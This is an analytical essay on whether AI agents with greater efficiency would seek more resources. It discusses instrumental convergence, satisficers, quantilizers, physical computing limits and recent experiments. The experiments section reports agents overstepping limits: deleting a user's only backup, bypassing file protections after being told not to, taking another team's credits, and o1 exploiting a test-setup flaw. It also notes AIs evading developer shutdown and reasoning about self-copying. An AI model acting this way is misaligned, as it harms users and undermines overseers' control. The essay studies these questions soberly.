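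Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies the weakest. If there were ten times as much dust in large particles, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest group of galaxies. They also assume that the launching civilisation already has collectors around the Sun, so their calculation leaves out the resources needed to reach that stage.

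### When a resource pays for its own acquisition

In the demand model, the agent gives up something other than the resource, such as effort or safety, to get more of it. But when the resource is energy, the main thing the agent gives up may be energy. Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy, uses 10 to make solar panels and gets 12 back. If each unit of energy produces A units of output, its output rises from 100 × A to 102 × A. This is an improvement whether A is 1 or 1,000, and whether the agent values extra output a lot or very little.

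Any agent that always prefers more output will keep expanding as long as each unit of energy it uses to acquire more returns over one unit, if expansion has no other downside. Whether it keeps expanding depends on how efficiently it acquires energy, not how efficiently it uses it, because acquisition efficiency determines which sources return more energy than they take to exploit. A source that returns 0.8 units for each unit used is not worth exploiting, but it becomes worthwhile once better technology raises the return to 8.

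The solar collectors could produce far more energy than it takes to build them. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, use the power to launch rock into orbit and turn the rock into more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that each square metre of collector would take about 700 megajoules to make and would deliver that much energy in about three days. Growth would be slow at first because collectors take five years to build, but the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, doing most of the work in the last four.

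In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a more general version of this result. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that an agent doesn't care what happens in one of them. They call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it may need resources at first but causes no lasting loss of resources, as with solar panels that generate as much energy as was used to make them. If the plan yields resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes something from the region.

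The proof is sound, but its assumptions favour expansion. The agent finds the best possible plan and values only the final state of the universe, so it loses nothing by waiting. The model also doesn't separately represent how rivals would respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that extra options can't make an agent worse off if it gives up nothing to get them and its existing options stay unchanged, but that acquiring real resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response.

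### Delay and discounting

Many agents would value a reward less the longer they had to wait for it. If an agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the value of a reward shrinks exponentially with the delay. Probes can't travel faster than light, so the number of stars they reach grows much more slowly than the discount, roughly with the square or cube of time. The agent therefore seems to have little reason to expand.

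*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the value of future rewards to a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and counts rewards for half as much every ten years. The post puts 97% of the total value in the first ten years, but this is an arithmetic error. Its formula gives about 3% for the first ten years and takes a century to reach 97%. The distant future still adds little value, and it would add far less for an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people and discounts by its own sense of time.

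Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks the value of what an agent spends on later expansion as well as what it gains. Suppose that a thousand years from now an agent could spend one unit of energy on a probe that would return ten units 50 years later. Both amounts are worth almost nothing today, but when the agent decides whether to send the probe, only the 50-year gap between them matters. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that gap reduces the return to 22% of its value, so the ten units are worth 2.2 and the probe is still worth sending.

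This answers the claim that a discounting agent must eventually stop expanding, but an expansion is worthwhile only if its return is large enough to make up for the wait. Bostrom refers to the required return only as a "constant factor", but it can be enormous. The next table uses discount factors from the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) to show how much a unit of energy must return if the agent values energy in proportion to its amount.

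| Discount rate per year | Return needed after 50 years | After 230 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 4.6 | 1,100 | 17 trillion |
| 7% | 38 | 18 million | 3 × 10³¹ |

Reflective Disequilibrium suggests that a probe could surround another star with collectors and harvest, in one year, roughly 10¹⁵ times the energy its journey took. That return would justify waiting 230 years at any of these rates, or 1,000 years at 3%, but not 1,000 years at 7%.

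Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a probe sent there would have to return more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the resources spent on it, which no galaxy could provide. An agent with a small but constant discount rate might therefore fill our galaxy and go no further. Bostrom describes an agent that keeps expanding until the growth of the universe puts everything else out of reach, but only an agent that hardly discounts the future at all would do this.

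Travelling close to the speed of light would help less than one might expect. At 99% of that speed, a journey of ten light-years takes about ten years on Earth but only 17 months on board. The economist Paul Krugman showed in a half-joking paper, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (2010), that interest should be calculated over the longer time, because a merchant could have bought a bond at home instead of sending a cargo.

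An agent deciding when to leave the Solar System would also compare the trip with investments at home. While new collectors near the Sun return hundreds of times the energy used to build them within five years, a probe that takes decades to arrive is a poor use of energy. The agent would probably use up nearby opportunities first, which would postpone distant expansion but not prevent it.

### Development costs, risk and rivals

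The price of one successful probe doesn't include the research needed to design it. Bostrom recognises that a singleton might not fund this research if it discounted the future steeply, and that it might avoid a technology that could threaten its stability.

A large one-off loss from expanding matters most to an agent with bounded utility. Suppose its utility is −1/Q, where Q is its output, and it already produces 1,000 units with its existing resources. Unlimited resources could add at most 0.001 to its utility, so it would reject any project with a one-off utility loss greater than that. If it became ten times as efficient at using its existing resources, expansion could add at most 0.0001. Better technology would lead this agent to expand only if it cut the one-off loss by more than a factor of ten.

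Risk can also keep c high when resources are technically easy to acquire. An AI might be able to rent extra computing power for a few dollars, but if its developers would shut it down for doing so, it could lose the chance to achieve any of its goals. More efficient chips would not reduce that risk. Technology that made the AI harder to detect or stop would lower c, so it could raise the AI's demand for resources even if it saved no energy.

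Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek near-absolute power. The exceptions are agents that already have very good prospects and agents that would have to give up a great deal to seek power. In a world of many powerful rivals, where no agent can hope for that much control, it is much harder to predict what an agent will do from the usefulness of power.

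Bostrom similarly concedes that expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire resources or turn them into something useful. The same may be true of agents with equally powerful competitors, and others may already have claimed everything a latecomer could reach. Today's AI agents can't build self-reproducing machines and depend on people for chips and electricity, so his argument for unlimited acquisition doesn't apply to them.

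Rivals can also encourage expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would all happily leave the universe alone, except that each fears another will take it and use it against them. Since claiming resources first takes little effort and waiting is dangerous, they all expand. But an agent that expects others to seize 2% of its holdings each year has to discount future returns by at least that much, which makes slow projects less attractive. Competition could therefore make agents grab nearby resources sooner and invest less in distant ones.

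### Goals that give weight to leaving things alone

An agent may also have its own reasons not to take a resource. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who argues that an agent would acquire resources without limit has to show that nothing else the agent cares about would outweigh the gain.

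Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a condition under which an agent will take resources from a region it cares about. If what happens in the region can change the agent's utility by at most some fixed amount, the agent will take the resources when using them elsewhere adds more utility than that. Caring about the region also gives the agent a reason to leave it alone only if the agent prefers the region as it is. In one of their examples, the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, including those in the region. It changes some of the region's zeros to ones and burns nearly all the rest for energy.

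Greater efficiency can weaken or strengthen the effect of a preference against disturbing the environment. Suppose an agent loses 5 points if it disturbs a lake that could supply 10 units of energy, and scores a point for each contract it checks. If it can check 0.4 contracts per unit of energy, the lake's energy is worth 4 points and the agent leaves the lake alone. If it can check 4 contracts per unit, the energy is worth 40 points and the agent drains the lake. For an agent with ρ above 1, the same energy becomes less valuable as efficiency rises, so a preference strong enough to protect the lake before the improvement would still protect it afterwards.

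## Whether a limited goal keeps demand limited

In the demand model, an agent with a fixed target has zero rebound. If it has to make 32 paperclips and becomes ten times as efficient, it needs a tenth of the wire and electricity, and it can stop once it has the paperclips. But the model assumes that the agent can be sure it has met its target, and no agent can be completely sure of anything.

### Thirty-two paperclips

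Bostrom uses his paperclip example to argue that even a very modest goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility and cares only about having made 32 paperclips that meet the specification. It might have miscounted, or one clip might be slightly too short. It can use extra resources to inspect the clips and fix any faults, then test them a second and a third time. Each round helps less than the last, but the agent keeps testing as long as nothing else it could do has higher expected utility.

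Suppose an agent gets 1 point for success, starts with a 10% doubt about its success, and halves the remaining doubt with each check. The first check adds 0.05 points to its expected score, the second 0.025 and the tenth about 0.0001. If checks deduct no points, even the hundredth is worth making. If each check deducts 0.001 points, the agent makes six and stops, because a seventh would add only about 0.0008.

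| Cost per check (points) | Checks made | Doubt remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6 | 0.16% |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 0.02% |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 0.00015% |
| 0 | No limit | Shrinks towards zero |

Whether energy use rises or falls depends on why the cost of a check fell. Suppose each check initially takes one unit of energy. If better instruments cut both the energy and the cost of a check tenfold, the agent makes nine checks instead of six but uses 0.9 units instead of 6. If energy becomes ten times cheaper to acquire and the instruments stay the same, the agent also makes nine checks, but uses 9 units. Even a thousandfold fall in the cost of acquiring energy raises energy use only from 6 units to 16.

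As acquisition cost falls, demand grows faster if doubt is harder to remove. If the agent has to double its total energy use each time it halves the doubt, its demand follows the formula for ρ = 2, and a thousandfold fall in acquisition cost raises demand about 32-fold. Demand has no limit only when acquisition cost is zero, which is the condition Bostrom attaches to the example.

People stop counting paperclips because they get tired and have other things to do. An agent that cares only about the paperclips loses nothing by working all night. It would have reason to stop only if continuing lowered its chance of success, for example because its owners might shut it down and melt the paperclips. That risk would restrain a weak agent much more than a singleton.

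The same reasoning applies to protecting the result. If the goal is for the 32 paperclips to exist a century from now, every extra lock, guard and spare copy makes that slightly more likely.

### Settling for good enough

One natural fix is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is a 95% chance of 32 good paperclips, and making and counting them gives a 97% chance, the agent does not need to check further.

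The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A satisficer would also reach its threshold by building a second AI that maximises the chance of success, so it might build one or rewrite its own code to become one. Yudkowsky compares it to a very lazy person who can create tireless servants, and who may find that creating them takes the least effort.

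The objection shows that satisficing permits extreme plans, but not that it leads to them. If several plans reach the threshold, the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one the agent picks. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of would probably just make the paperclips. An agent that looks for the plan needing the least effort is more worrying, because better technology could make building a maximiser the easiest plan.

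Yudkowsky also doubts that training would produce only limited goals. He expects it to give an AI perhaps a hundred jumbled preferences, and thinks that a preference about the whole world is simpler than one limited in space, time and effort. At least one of these preferences would then probably always be slightly better satisfied by using more energy, and he thinks one is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's output.

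The more preferences an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is unbounded. If each of a hundred preferences has an independent 1% chance of being unbounded, the chance that at least one is unbounded is 63%. At 5% each, it is over 99%. The tiny linear term in the earlier demand model was an unbounded preference.

But, as that model showed, a weak unbounded preference has no effect on demand while resources cost more than they are worth under that preference. A large set of preferences is also more likely to include one against disturbing the world, which could limit demand if it is strong enough to outweigh the unbounded ones. Yudkowsky's claim that unbounded preferences are simpler for training to find is plausible, but he offers no experimental evidence for it.

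### Costs and deadlines as part of the goal

Bostrom's agent keeps checking because checking doesn't lower its score, so developers could add a penalty for resource use to its goal. Suppose it loses 0.001 points for every unit of energy it uses. Checking can add at most 0.1 points in total, so the agent will never use more than 100 units on it. Better technology can't raise this limit, because the penalty is part of the agent's goal and doesn't depend on how hard energy is to get.

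A charge covers only the resources it measures, so an agent charged for electricity might burn diesel instead, or get people and other AIs to do the checking with their own supplies. The same problem would arise if a satisficer had a maximising assistant whose resource use the charge didn't count.

A charge may also have to be larger than theory suggests. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) found this with small agents in a simple grid world. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they could also earn up to 0.75 points per attempt by relieving three artificial needs. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

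The agents would have earned the most reward by resetting the needs once or twice and still reaching the goal, but they failed to learn this strategy. A penalty of 0.1 points per reset led agents to complete the task in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20 runs. Capping a reward limits what an agent can gain from a shortcut, but it doesn't ensure that training will produce the behaviour that earns the most.

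Developers can also limit a goal in time. An agent that cares only about whether the paperclips exist at five o'clock today gains nothing from a research programme or space probe that won't produce results until next year. This rules out nearly all of the expansion that Bostrom describes. But the agent might still rent every available computer this afternoon, and the faster its technology works, the more it can do before the deadline.

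Limiting a goal to one region of space does less to limit demand. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but still gathers matter from elsewhere to run and defend that planet. Restraining such an agent requires limiting where it acts as well as which places it cares about.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a related method called myopic training, in which events after a set period do not affect how the model is updated. The model gets no reward for long-term plans, so long-term goals are less useful during training, though it could still acquire one by accident. The paper cites experiments by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with feedback on whether each step looked acceptable, prevented language model agents from learning to cheat over several steps.

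### Quantilizers

In 2015 the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that avoids extreme plans by choosing partly at random. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), the designer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans people would choose for a task, weighted by how often they would choose them. The agent ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10% or 1%.

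Suppose one person in a million, asked to obtain 32 paperclips, would seize a factory to be certain of getting them. If that plan has the highest expected utility, a maximiser will choose it. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% can make any plan at most 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, so its chance of seizing the factory is at most 1 in 10,000. This gives Taylor's guarantee that the expected harm is at most 100 times what the base distribution would cause, or 10 times for an agent that picks from the top 10%.

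This also answers Yudkowsky's objection to satisficers. If people hardly ever respond to a request for paperclips by building a maximiser, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so either. The guarantee holds even if new technology makes that plan far more effective, because a higher score can't raise the plan's probability above the cap.

A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, but leaves open how to find a trustworthy base distribution. If designers weighted every physically possible plan equally, and most of those plans involved gathering resources, then for most goals the top 1% would consist largely of such plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, so choosing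 at random from good plans does not by itself protect against this.

MIRI also lists Taylor's findings that quantilizers perform poorly when they face the same situation repeatedly and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Small risks also add up. If each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous, an agent that makes 10,000 independent choices has a 63% chance of making at least one disastrous choice.

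Making a quantilizer safer also makes it less capable. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of plans will seldom find one much better than what one person in ten would do. To find plans that only one person in a million would think of, it has to pick from the top millionth, and the guarantee then allows a million times the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that methods that make agents optimise less strongly will reduce performance too much to be cost-effective.

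### When someone else builds a more ambitious AI

That loss of performance matters because developers choose which AIs to build. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. In his example, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on. An AI that doesn't try hard can't cure cancer, so developers have a financial reason to replace it with one that tries hard.

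Yudkowsky cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The testers told it to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of text, but a fault stopped that computer from starting. The model found a mistake in the setup of the surrounding system, used the mistake to start a new copy of the computer, and had the copy print the text. Yudkowsky thinks that training a model to solve hard problems tends to make it persistent in this way, and that no equally simple training would produce a model that solves them without this persistence.

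The example shows persistence, but it is weak evidence of an unlimited goal, since o1 was trying to get what the testers had asked for. Customers would pay a lot for an AI that works tirelessly on their tasks and stops when it finishes, but nothing extra for one that goes on to collect electricity for itself. Competition therefore favours AIs that work hard, and it would favour AIs that seek resources for themselves only if training for hard work also produced that tendency. An AI limited to its customers' tasks could still use enormous resources if customers kept giving it more to do.

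Rivalry between AIs would create stronger pressure to use more resources. In *On Eating the Sun*, Taylor predicts that within 10,000 years advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers and other machines. If many agents compete, those with more machines have an advantage, so each has reason to claim material before the others do. An agent that needs little would then leave more for its rivals, and total use may hardly fall.

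Taylor expects much the same result if the agents coordinate well enough to act as one. Such a group might be cautious about decisions that are hard to reverse, but Taylor thinks it would still use the Sun, because it could later convert the machines made from it into other machines. That reason would not persuade a group that valued the Sun as more than material and wanted to keep it as it is, since converting the machines would not restore the Sun.

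Coordination would therefore preserve resources only if the members wanted or had agreed to leave them unused. It would also have to include everyone able to build an ambitious AI. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. At 99% each, it is 90%. The members would need to detect any secret project early enough to stop it, and keep doing so as such projects became cheaper. Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere, which would have to meet the same conditions.

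### How language models treat limited goals

Experiments can partly answer whether effort and appetite go together. The simplest is to give a model a target and see whether it stops there. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran this test on two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step, the model chose how much to consume. Consumption raised a level that also drifted at random. The model earned one point per unit consumed, but when the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of difference. Each model played ten games of 100 steps.

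With one target, both models mostly kept the level on target. With two independent targets, they often behaved well for a while and then pushed one level far too high. In the most extreme game that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption step by step to 325 units at a time and finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100.

In another test, the models divided ten units per step between two goals, with diminishing returns to each. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting the units fairly evenly, then put all ten into the same goal for the rest of the game. The models did better with a hint that balance was preferable, but they still sometimes failed.

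These models were consuming resources that lowered their own score, so an unlimited desire for resources is a poor explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several others, including that the models tend to copy their own previous answers. They give no overall failure rates, and current models are far more capable than the ones they tested. The experiment does show that a model can understand a limited goal, follow it for dozens of steps and then stop following it.

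Newer studies have tested whether agents stay within the limits of an ordinary request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials of four coding products across 500 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk files and the only backup of important passwords. Three of the four products deleted the backup.

On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. The rate also depended on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products and was lowest in the one that asks the user before continuing. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found little overstepping on average in three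 more recent models, but one, Kimi K3, continued to bypass file protections after it was explicitly told not to.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested behavior that is closer to acquiring resources than deleting too many files is. It gave ten models office-style tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. In another, it could run a job from an account with a larger quota than its own. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

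| Change to the scenario | Change in the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot succeed | +15.7 percentage points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The instructions call success critical | 0 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

The last row is the most informative about demand, because it shows that the models almost never took an extra resource that was allowed but useless for the task. In most of the other cases, they tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that failed. This looks like persistence on an assigned job, as with o1, and there is little sign of models collecting resources for later. The overall rate somewhat overstates rule-breaking, since about 18 of the 86 cases came from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

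Telling a model the price of a resource may not be enough to limit its demand. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) reports that the model qwen-plus did not limit the tools it acquired for 67 customer-service tasks, even though its instructions listed what each tool cost. That comparison used only one prompt, so better instructions might have worked. Metoyer's agents were charged during training, which is a different and probably stronger kind of limit.

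If Yudkowsky is right that training on hard problems produces persistence in general, signs of seeking power and resources might increase as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at successive stages of its training, using 76 prompts about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself and deceiving people. The share of answers with reasoning of this kind was 25% after the model had trained on example answers, and 38% after a stage that taught it to favour better answers over worse ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The share peaked at 46% early in that stage, so more than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and it fell to 12% by the end.

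That is evidence against a steady increase, but it comes from a single small model. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is especially uncertain. The test also measured only what the model wrote, and the model had no access to real resources. Yudkowsky warns against concluding that someone has no ambitions based on how they behave when nobody has offered them anything large, and the same caution applies to all of these tests.

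## Physical limits on efficiency

Physics limits an agent's efficiency, A, although the demand model lets it rise forever. Once A reaches that limit, output, Q, can grow only as fast as resource use, E, because Q = A × E. An agent then needs twice as much energy to check twice as many contracts.

Once efficiency reaches its ceiling, there is also nothing left in the model that can reduce demand. Better technology can still lower the acquisition cost, c, but a lower cost never reduces an agent's demand. Suppose an agent with ρ = 2 starts with a demand of 100 units of resource. A 200-fold gain in efficiency cuts its demand to 7 units. If efficiency then stops rising while acquisition cost falls 200-fold, demand returns to 100 units, and a further 100-fold fall in cost raises it to 1,000. How soon this matters depends on how far today's technology is from the ceiling.

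### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) illustrates this with addition. A computer that adds 2 and 2 keeps only the answer, 4, which could also have come from 1 and 3. The information about which numbers it added ends up in the random motion of particles, which is heat.

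Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer that could release its heat into surroundings at 3 kelvin could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule.

Nvidia's H100 chip does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, each operation uses as much energy as erasing about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. Newer chips are more efficient but still very far from the limit. Estimates of the gap vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) puts it at a factor of about 10⁸, and *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale*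 (2026) puts it at about 10¹⁰. *Photons = Tokens* gives separate figures for a single logic gate and for a whole token.

| What uses the energy | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|
| One switch of a modern logic gate | 10³ to 10⁶ |
| One 4-bit operation on the best possible conventional chip | About 7 × 10⁴ |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | About 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| One token from a language model | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

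A model uses so much energy per token because it does about a trillion operations to produce each one. Better algorithms could reduce that energy use without any change to the chips.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that the best conventional chip could be about 200 times as efficient as the chips of that time. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably, and even a simple operation switches about 30 transistors. Charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. In the chips they describe, sending one bit off the chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules.

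If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, conventional chips would reach that ceiling around 2039, about 16 years after the estimate. Ho and colleagues aimed only to be right to within a factor of ten, and an error that large would move the date several years either way. Gains beyond the ceiling would need a different kind of computer.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Landauer thought this was impractical because its memory would soon fill up with records of every step. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, although Bennett later showed how to save much of that time by using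 somewhat more memory.

Reversible computers still give off some heat, and more of it the faster they run. According to FirstPrinciples, a reversible chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip for half the power. By the same rule, ten chips at a tenth of the speed would do that work for a tenth of the power. This makes reversible computing attractive for AI, which already divides its work among many chips. But it saves energy by using more hardware, so an agent that adopted it might need less electricity but more material.

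Slow chips also have more time to leak charge. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) finds that a tenfold gain in peak efficiency for a common family of reversible designs makes each step ten times slower. It also requires a hundredfold increase in the ratio of the time a circuit can hold its state to the time it takes to settle. Working hardware is still at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River, a test chip from Earley's company, Vaire Computing, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same calculation.

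Correcting errors uses some of the energy that reversible computing would otherwise save. Earley discusses an imaginary computer made of perfectly hard billiard balls on a frictionless table, which would need no power once the balls were moving. Bennett calculated that the varying gravitational pull of gas around nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting an error means removing unwanted information, and the computer eventually has to use at least the energy that Landauer's limit requires for erasing it.

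Heat also limits how large a single computer can usefully get. In an ordinary computer, heat has to escape through the surface, so a sphere ten times as wide contains 1,000 times as much material but can compute only 100 times as fast. Earley shows that a reversible computer could compute about 316 times as fast as one a tenth as wide. In both cases, doubling the output of one large computer takes more than twice the material. An agent could avoid this by building many smaller computers far apart, but they would take longer to exchange results.

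### Lloyd's bound and the mass of the Sun

There may also be a limit on how fast a given amount of matter can compute, however little energy it gives off. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics that a system with less energy takes longer to change from one distinguishable state to another. Each step of a computation needs such a change, so:

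operations per second ≤ 2 × energy ÷ (πħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total number of operations per second, because each processor then runs more slowly. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* starts from this bound. If a computer's speed and memory depend on the energy it contains, and nearly all of that energy is in its mass, an agent needs matter to build computers even if they use hardly any power. Taylor expects the need for matter to be much larger than the need for energy to run the computers. The Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years, so an agent that wanted as much computing as possible would eventually want the Sun's matter as well as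 its light.

That speed would be hard to combine with such low power use, by Lloyd's own figures. Even if a one-kilogram computer at the limit made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's output. The computer would also have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits, and concludes that the heat from correcting errors would force the computer to run more slowly.

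Physicists also disagree about whether energy alone limits speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical quantum computer whose speed relative to its energy grows without limit as the calculation gets longer. Jordan argues that a real bound needs further assumptions, such as a limit on how densely a computer can store information. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives the bound from energy alone. Jordan's design would not necessarily reduce the demand for matter, because it uses about one extra quantum bit for each step of the calculation.

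A weaker form of Taylor's argument doesn't depend on Lloyd's bound. Any given computer design does a limited number of operations per second for each kilogram of hardware. An agent that wants more operations per second but can't improve the design has to build more computers. If it ran reversible chips slowly to save energy, it would need even more of them.

Matter is far from being the main constraint. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, might do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵, and even if we count the many simpler steps within each of its operations, the gap is more than 10²⁰-fold. An agent that found a way to use this capacity could therefore get vastly more computing from the matter it already had.

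Taylor's prediction about the Sun is therefore highly speculative. It assumes that some agent will soon want nearly unlimited computing, and it depends on technology that Taylor acknowledges doesn't exist. It would be more persuasive if building more computers proved much easier than designing better ones.

### Goals that need physical objects

An agent whose goal is to make physical objects can reach its efficiency limit much sooner. Suppose it makes one-gram steel paperclips and wastes a gram of wire on each. Perfect machinery would halve the wire needed per clip, but each clip would still take a gram of steel unless the agent's goal allowed lighter ones. The energy needed to bend each clip could keep falling even after that.

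An agent with a fixed target of 32 paperclips needs at least 32 grams of steel, not counting what the machinery and any checking require, but if the target is unlimited, this minimum grows with every paperclip. A 200-fold improvement in chips would barely reduce an agent's need for steel, though it might help the agent find more ore.

The matter in an object also can't be used for anything else while the agent wants the object to exist, so an agent that wants a billion paperclips to exist at once cannot save steel by waiting. A patient agent can reuse a computer, however, and get twice as much computation from the same machine by running it for twice as long. Taylor's agents want more machines largely because they are in a hurry, either to develop new technology or to keep ahead of rivals.

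### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced minds to lose interest in spreading outwards. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that they move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient systems, and eventually into something like a black hole. Smart compares this to the way different embryos of a species develop into much the same form. Civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be rare "developmental failures". Smart wrote in the paper's subtitle that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, but in *the goodness of the universe* (2021) he says only that they "may be developmentally-fated" to turn inward.

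If Smart is right, an advanced AI would have little reason to gather distant resources now. Computers have become smaller and denser as they improved, and compactness is an advantage because signals take less time to cross the computer. But that trend falls well short of establishing a law that applies to all advanced minds, and the comparison with embryos doesn't establish one either.

Lloyd's calculations also suggest that a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole could do no more operations per second than a kilogram filling a litre. Its memory would be much smaller, about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits compared with 2 × 10³¹. Compression would help with long calculations in which each step depends on the last, but an agent would still need more mass to do more computation in total.

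An agent could also favour compact computers and still expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation might keep most of its activity in dense local computers while sending backup archives and probes that need few resources to nearby stars. If expansion takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, a preference for compact computers is only a weak reason not to expand.

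### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit gives an agent a possible reason to delay its computing, because erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, therefore suggest that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, as animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Space is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a final temperature near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, when a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could today.

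Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin a more realistic working temperature, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. At that temperature, the gain would be only roughly 300 million-fold, but the Earth's mass would still support as much computation as the mass of hundreds of Suns could today.

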